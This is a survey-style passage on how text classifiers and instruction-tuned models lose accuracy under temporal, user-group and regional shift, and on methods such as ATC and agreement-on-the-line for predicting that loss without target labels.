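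A fine-tuned model can become outdated through both its pretraining text and its labelled examples. Luu and colleagues tested whether newer unlabelled text was enough to update the model. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on text from the latest period, then fine-tuned it on the oldest labelled examples. On the party task, this raised the score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8, while fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 gave 78.0. For scientific terms, newer text raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, but text from the oldest period raised it to 66.4, so the model benefited from more scientific text regardless of its date.

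The conference task is an exception. Training on newer text raised the old model's score from 72.0 to 86.0, slightly above the 85.0 of a model fine-tuned on new labels. However, the same training lowered that newer model's score from 85.0 to 79.4, so results on this task may be erratic.

Agarwal and Nenkova had more success with self-labelling. An old model labels newer texts, and a second model trains on these texts together with the original labelled ones. For RoBERTa, this raised scores by an average of 1.4 points on sentiment and 1.0 on news sections. Training on correctly labelled new texts raised them by 2.5 and 5.8 points.

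All these studies of classifiers over time use models from 2019 or earlier. The yearly rates of performance loss they report are evidence about the tasks studied and may not apply to current models.

### Chatbot prompts over time, between groups and between regions

The 2026 study by Seegmiller and Preum compares shift over time with shift between groups of users. It concerns how well language models follow instructions, not how well they classify texts. The data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 with people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI models. From these, Seegmiller and Preum took 479,000 distinct English opening prompts, with the first reply to each, and divided them in three ways:

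- Time: 12 equal blocks in date order, which they call months.
- User groups: eight groups defined by how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day, with internet addresses standing in for people.
- Regions: nine cities and states, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

This gave 27 training sets and 192 pairings of a training set with a shifted test set. They fine-tuned three models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each training set, producing 81 fine-tuned models. For every pairing, they compared the fine-tuned model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts like those in the test set. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

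| | Time | User groups | Regions | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings | 64 | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| MAUVE (1 means identical) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Delta-score (0.5 means no shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (higher means more shared phrases) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Shifted model loses | 44.4% | 87.2% | 88.2% | not reported |
| Shifted model wins | 37.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% | not reported |
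| Tie | 15.9% | 9.3% | 8.8% | not reported |

By all three measures, the shift between user groups is smaller than the shift over time, yet the loss rate between user groups is about twice as high. The MAUVE between prompts from Tokyo and prompts from California is 0.54, the same as the average over time, but models trained on the Tokyo prompts and tested on the California prompts lost 77 per cent of comparisons, compared with 44 per cent over time. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one on any of the three kinds of shift.

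Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. Heavy users often sent variations of one template, while light users asked about a wider range of subjects. The researchers paired the most typical training prompts with the least typical test prompts, so the differences in these pairs are larger than average.

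### What a loss rate means

When two classifiers are tested on the same texts, the difference in their accuracy is the share of texts that only one gets right minus the share that only the other gets right. A loss rate leaves out that subtraction, so it can be larger than the drop in accuracy. In the worked example's concept shift, the retrained classifier alone is right on 40 per cent of reviews, and the old one alone is right on 10 per cent. The old classifier's loss rate is therefore 40 per cent, while its accuracy is 30 percentage points lower.

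The loss rate exceeds the win rate by about 7 points over time, 85 between user groups and 87 between regions. With ties in 16 per cent of comparisons, two equally good models would each lose 42 per cent, only slightly below the 44 per cent loss rate over time. Even the large gaps measure only how often the judge preferred the oracle's answer, so a small but consistent advantage could produce the same loss rate as a large one.

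Seegmiller and Preum report that shift and loss both increase with the time between training and test prompts. The increase in loss is probably modest, because loss rates vary across the time pairings about as much as they would by chance. The reported standard deviation is about 5 points, which is what chance alone would produce with 100 prompts per comparison and a loss rate near 44 per cent.

### What else differs between the models

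In each pair, the shifted model and the oracle have the same base model, training procedure and number of training examples (5,000 for regions and 10,000 otherwise). Training size therefore cannot explain why the shifted model performs worse than the oracle, but some oracles match their test sets more closely than others.

For shifts over time, the oracle trains on a sample from all months up to and including the test month. If the shifted model trains on months 0 to 3 and is tested on month 7, about half the oracle's examples come from those same four months and only an eighth come from month 7. For shifts between user groups or regions, all of the oracle's examples come from the test group or region, and none of the shifted model's do. Loss rates for user groups and regions are therefore bound to be higher than those over time, even if the underlying shifts matter equally.

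This may not be the whole explanation. Between user groups, the oracle won 98 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, against a model with the same pretraining. Near-copies of test prompts in the oracle's training data may have contributed. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts and kept test prompts out of that data, but they do not report splitting the training and test data by user. An oracle for heavy users may therefore have trained on other versions of a template that the same person used in the test prompts. This would explain less of the result for light users, whose prompts are more varied.

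Some of the difference between regions may also come from a few particular users or from language. The published examples from Pennsylvania include two requests for scripts about college sports, and those from Massachusetts include two for "vividly detailed" stories. One example from Paris is in French, although the data were supposed to be in English.

Several OpenAI models wrote the replies used for training, and Seegmiller and Preum report no control for which model wrote them. This could contribute to the loss over time, because the oracle always trains on newer replies than the shifted model. If OpenAI's models improved during the year, the oracle learned from better replies, and its advantage would grow with the time gap even if users' prompts never changed. Differences between the OpenAI models cannot explain the average loss between user groups or regions, because every group serves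 as both training set and test set. A group with better replies would give its model an advantage both as the oracle and as the shifted model.

The random samples in the table provide a no-shift baseline for MAUVE and the other measures, but not for the loss rate. A control for the loss rate would be to train two models on separate random samples of the same prompts and have the judge compare them. Wins and losses should then be equal. A second version could draw the two samples from different people within one user group. If the model trained on the test users' own prompts still won nearly every time, differences between individuals would explain much of the loss now attributed to differences between groups.

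## Predicting the loss without labels from the new data

A correlation shows whether larger shifts tend to bring larger losses, but someone about to use a classifier on unlabelled texts needs to predict how many points of accuracy it will lose. Elsahar and Gallé predict this from a shift measure, using other domains that already have labels.

### From a shift measure to a forecast

Their method has four steps:

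1. Train a classifier on the source and measure its accuracy there.
2. For each of several labelled domains, measure the shift from the source and the drop in accuracy.
3. Fit a straight line that gives the drop for each value of the shift measure.
4. Measure the shift from the source to the unlabelled target, and read the drop off the line.

Suppose three labelled domains have shifts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and drops of 4, 7 and 10 points. A line fitted to them rises by 3 points for every 0.1 of shift, so the forecast drop for a new domain with a shift of 0.75 is 8.5 points. Each source needs its own line because the trend differs between sources. The forecast assumes the new domain follows the same line as the labelled ones.

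Elsahar and Gallé compare three families of measures.

**Domain classifiers.** The proxy A-distance is computed here as 1 − 2e, where e is the error of a classifier trained to tell source text from target text. (The paper's printed formula for e gives the accuracy instead, which would reverse the scale, but the plotted values fit the error.) The paper also introduces a variant, PAD*, which uses the same formula but trains the domain classifier on the last-layer vectors that a trained and frozen sentiment model uses to predict labels. If the sentiment model has learned to discard a difference between source and target, PAD* should not count it either.

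**Drop in confidence.** A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. The measure is the average confidence on source texts minus the average confidence on target texts. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a second version first calibrates the probabilities so that, for example, about 80 per cent of predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right. It uses temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on labelled source texts and leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

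**Reverse classification** uses the source classifier to label the target texts, then trains a second classifier on those labels. It tests both classifiers on held-out source texts and measures how much worse the second performs. Some of that gap comes from training on machine-made labels and would appear even without any shift. A variant, RCA*, therefore compares the second classifier with one trained on machine-labelled source texts.

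### Forecasts for 23 review domains

The sentiment experiment used the 506 pairs of Amazon, Yelp and IMDb domains described earlier. The classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and predate fine-tuned models such as BERT. The baseline always predicts the mean drop over the labelled domains. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Measure | Mean absolute error, in points | With a tag on every text |
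|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean drop | 5.20 | 4.35 |
| Reverse classification | 2.88 | 3.63 |
| Reverse classification, RCA* | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| Drop in confidence | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Drop in calibrated confidence | 2.67 | 2.81 |
| Proxy A-distance | 2.51 | 4.35 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 4.60 |
| All measures together | 2.22 | 3.02 |

Every measure roughly halved the baseline's error. Some of the remaining error came from noise in the measured accuracy drops, since an accuracy near 90 per cent on 1,000 test reviews has a standard error of about 1 point. Forecasts became usable with about three labelled domains and improved with more.

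The method helped much less with part-of-speech tagging, where drops varied so little that guessing the mean was off by only 1.06 points. PAD* and uncalibrated confidence reduced this error to 0.89, but the proxy A-distance raised it to 1.24. Predicting the drop is useful only when drops differ enough between domains to make the mean a bad guess.

### A difference that has nothing to do with the task

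Elsahar and Gallé then put one tag at the start of every source text and another at the start of every target text. The tags carry no information about sentiment, but they make the two corpora trivial to tell apart.

The proxy A-distance became 1 for every pair. A line fitted to points with the same shift value can only predict their average drop, so its error matches the baseline's exactly. Calibrated confidence still beat the baseline because it depends on how the sentiment model responds to a text, and the tag has little effect on that model's confidence. Even so, that advantage shrank from 49 to 35 per cent.

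PAD* did worse than the baseline, although it was designed to ignore such differences. The cause seems to be the depth of the sentiment model. With two layers, the last layer still carried the tag, and PAD* was close to 1 for nearly every pair. With five layers, the PAD* values spread out again, which suggests that deeper models had learned to discard the tag before the last layer. In real corpora, shortcuts such as signature lines could make a forecast less accurate in the same way.

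### Thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, do without the other labelled domains. Their method, average thresholded confidence or ATC, needs only labelled source texts that the classifier has not trained on, plus unlabelled target texts:

1. Measure accuracy on the held-out source texts, say 85 per cent.
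2. Find the confidence threshold that 85 per cent of those texts exceed.
3. Take the share of target texts above that threshold as the forecast accuracy.

If the model's confidence exceeds the threshold on 70 per cent of target texts, the predicted accuracy is 70 per cent. Confidence can be measured as the highest class probability or as the negative entropy, which is high when the probabilities concentrate on one class.

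They tested the method on two text datasets from WILDS, with fine-tuned DistilBERT models. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, after calibration:

| Estimate of target accuracy | Amazon | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on the target | 2.38 | 11.03 |
| Source accuracy minus the drop in confidence | 2.28 | 10.99 |
| Agreement of two models trained with different random seeds | 17.87 | 16.65 |
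| ATC | about 1.6 | 7.14 |

ATC was the most accurate on both, but its average error of 7 points on toxic comments is large. If the true accuracy is at least 80 per cent, hand-labelling 20 target comments would give about as good an estimate.

Garg and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which one feature always determines the label and another is only correlated with it. If that correlation weakens in the target, a classifier that relies on the second feature loses accuracy, and ATC estimates the loss correctly. If the range of the first feature shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy. ATC also did badly on images of object types absent from training, where its accuracy estimates were off by about 7 to 18 points on average, though the other methods did worse.

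The researchers also used those images to test regression on labelled domains. On one dataset, they fitted a line between confidence and accuracy using shifts among familiar kinds of object, then applied it to unfamiliar kinds. The line reduced the error of the confidence estimate from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC reached 10.2 without any labelled target data. A line learned from one kind of shift may therefore transfer poorly to another. In the review experiment, by contrast, nearly all the labelled domains and nearly all the targets were Amazon categories.

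### Agreement between models

Two classifiers can be compared on unlabelled texts by counting how often they choose the same label. Used directly as an estimate of accuracy, this count failed badly in the table above. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use it indirectly. As the section on measuring losses explained, many models' source and target accuracies often lie on a line after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹. Baek and colleagues found that when they do, the agreement between pairs of neural networks lies on nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so it can supply the slope a and intercept b that accuracy alone could not:

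1. Collect several neural networks trained on the source, and measure each one's accuracy on labelled source texts.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on source texts and on target texts.
3. Fit Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
4. Put each model's source accuracy into the same equation to forecast its target accuracy.

With a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, for instance, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on the source has a forecast of about 80 per cent on the target. This version is called ALine-S. A refinement, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair's agreement departs from the line. For models h and h′ it sets

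average of Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

where both averages run over the two models. Every pair gives one such equation, and with three or more models the system can be solved for each model's target accuracy.

Unlike ATC, the method gives a sign that its forecast may be unreliable: if the agreements do not lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. This happened with tissue images from different hospitals and with wildlife photographs, where ALine-D was off by about 5 points on average. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks.

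Nearly all the tests used images. The one text test used 99 question-answering models, with SQuAD as the source and the Amazon questions of Miller and colleagues as the target, and measured agreement by F1. The agreements fitted a line closely (R² = 0.94), and the average prediction error was 2.8 F1 points. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the result to question-answering models fine-tuned from different pretrained language models, which again shared one line. Neither result covers the text classification tasks where Yuan and colleagues found V-shaped or falling relations between source and target scores. The agreement plot should reveal such cases, but this still needs testing on text.

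### Recent tests on text

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, compared several methods of predicting accuracy with simply assuming that it will not change. He used reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes (short reviews by professional critics) and Yelp, all with balanced classes, and classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. For each source-target pair, he drew 100 samples of 250 reviews, starting with only source reviews and gradually replacing them with target reviews. The errors below, in points, are averages over the samples and the three models. DoC starts from average confidence and learns a correction from source samples. LEAP assumes label shift and uses the class shares to estimate accuracy.

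| Source and target | No change | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb to Rotten Tomatoes | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| IMDb to Yelp | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes to IMDb | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes to Yelp | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Yelp to IMDb | 6.7 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes | 10.2 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 |

ATC and DoC helped on the three pairs where accuracy changed most. On the other three, assuming no change was about as good or better, and ATC wrongly predicted a drop of a point or more when Rotten Tomatoes was the source. An accuracy near 90 per cent has a standard error of 1.9 points on 250 reviews, so those pairs had little change to predict beyond sampling error. LEAP's weak results are consistent with its assumption that the class shares change, since they never did here. In Moreo's separate experiments on label shift, which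 used tabular data, not text, LEAP came first, closely followed by DoC.

Sometimes a user only needs to know which domains a classifier will perform worst on. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, using offensive tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 Amazon categories. The classifiers included a fine-tuned RoBERTa and two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples. A second model, the error predictor, predicted whether the classifier was right about each text. The share of texts it predicted the classifier got right was the estimate of the classifier's accuracy on that domain.

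Using language models to predict the classifier's errors produced domain rankings that matched the true ones more closely and more consistently than the alternatives did. For the rankings to be reliable, the domains had to differ substantially in accuracy, and the predictor had to flag the texts that the classifier got wrong. Rammouz and colleagues checked the first condition by adding artificial errors to one domain after another, and the rankings became more reliable as the gaps in accuracy widened. With roughly 900 tweets per city, even hand labels would not reliably order cities whose accuracies differ by one percentage point.

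They also conclude that measures of drift are unstable for ranking, but their experiment is a poor test of that. Their "semantic drift" baseline is the highest similarity between the predicted label and any possible label. If the prediction is itself one of those labels, this similarity is always 1, whatever the texts contain.

*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) continues the regression approach but replaces the straight line with a learned function, which estimates a new model's performance from many descriptors of the difference between source and target. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fits a line between accuracy and the consistency of a model's own answers, using eleven language models to forecast the accuracy of the twelfth. The average error was about 3 points on question-answering and reasoning datasets. However, this method forecasts a new model's accuracy on an existing dataset. It cannot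 forecast performance on an unlabelled dataset, because fitting the line requires the other models' true accuracies on that dataset.

### Why no method survives arbitrary concept shift

The one-word classifier shows where estimates based on confidence go wrong. Its confidence is 0.8 for reviews with the word and 0.6 for the others, which is perfectly calibrated on the source. With any threshold between those values, ATC counts only the reviews with the word, which are half the source. To match the source accuracy of 0.70, it must also count 40 per cent of the reviews without the word, picked at random.

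| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.64 | 0.725 | 0.40 |
| Average confidence | 0.64 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| ATC | 0.52 | 0.625 | 0.70 |

Average confidence is exact under the covariate shift, where calibration carries over to the target. ATC is not exact there, so its good record depends on how real classifiers behave, not on a general guarantee. Under the concept shift, both methods forecast no loss. ALine would do the same because the texts have not changed, so any two models agree exactly as often as before and the agreements lie on a perfect line with a = 1 and b = 0. The warning sign therefore does not appear, even though the forecast is 30 points too high.

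No algorithm can determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled target data without assumptions about the shift, because the target labels could make every prediction right or every prediction wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that, even when the source distribution p(x,y) and the target distribution p(x) are known exactly, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if these distributions and the assumptions together allow just one p(y|x) in the target. If two labellings remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, but the available data are the same in both cases.

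The loss can be estimated without labels by assuming either covariate shift, which carries p(y|x) over from the source, at least for the kinds of text the source contains, or label shift, which carries over p(x|y). The two assumptions can give different answers for the same texts, as they did in the first section when 37.5 per cent of reviews contained the word, so no method can be right under both. Regression on labelled domains adds information, but it accounts for a change in labelling only if the new domain's labels change in the same way as those of the domains used to fit the line.

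Labelling a small sample of the target data removes the ambiguity. If accuracy is about 90 per cent, a random sample of 125 labelled target reviews estimates it with an average error of 2.1 points, the same as PAD* achieved in the review experiment. The estimate is valid whatever type of shift has occurred.
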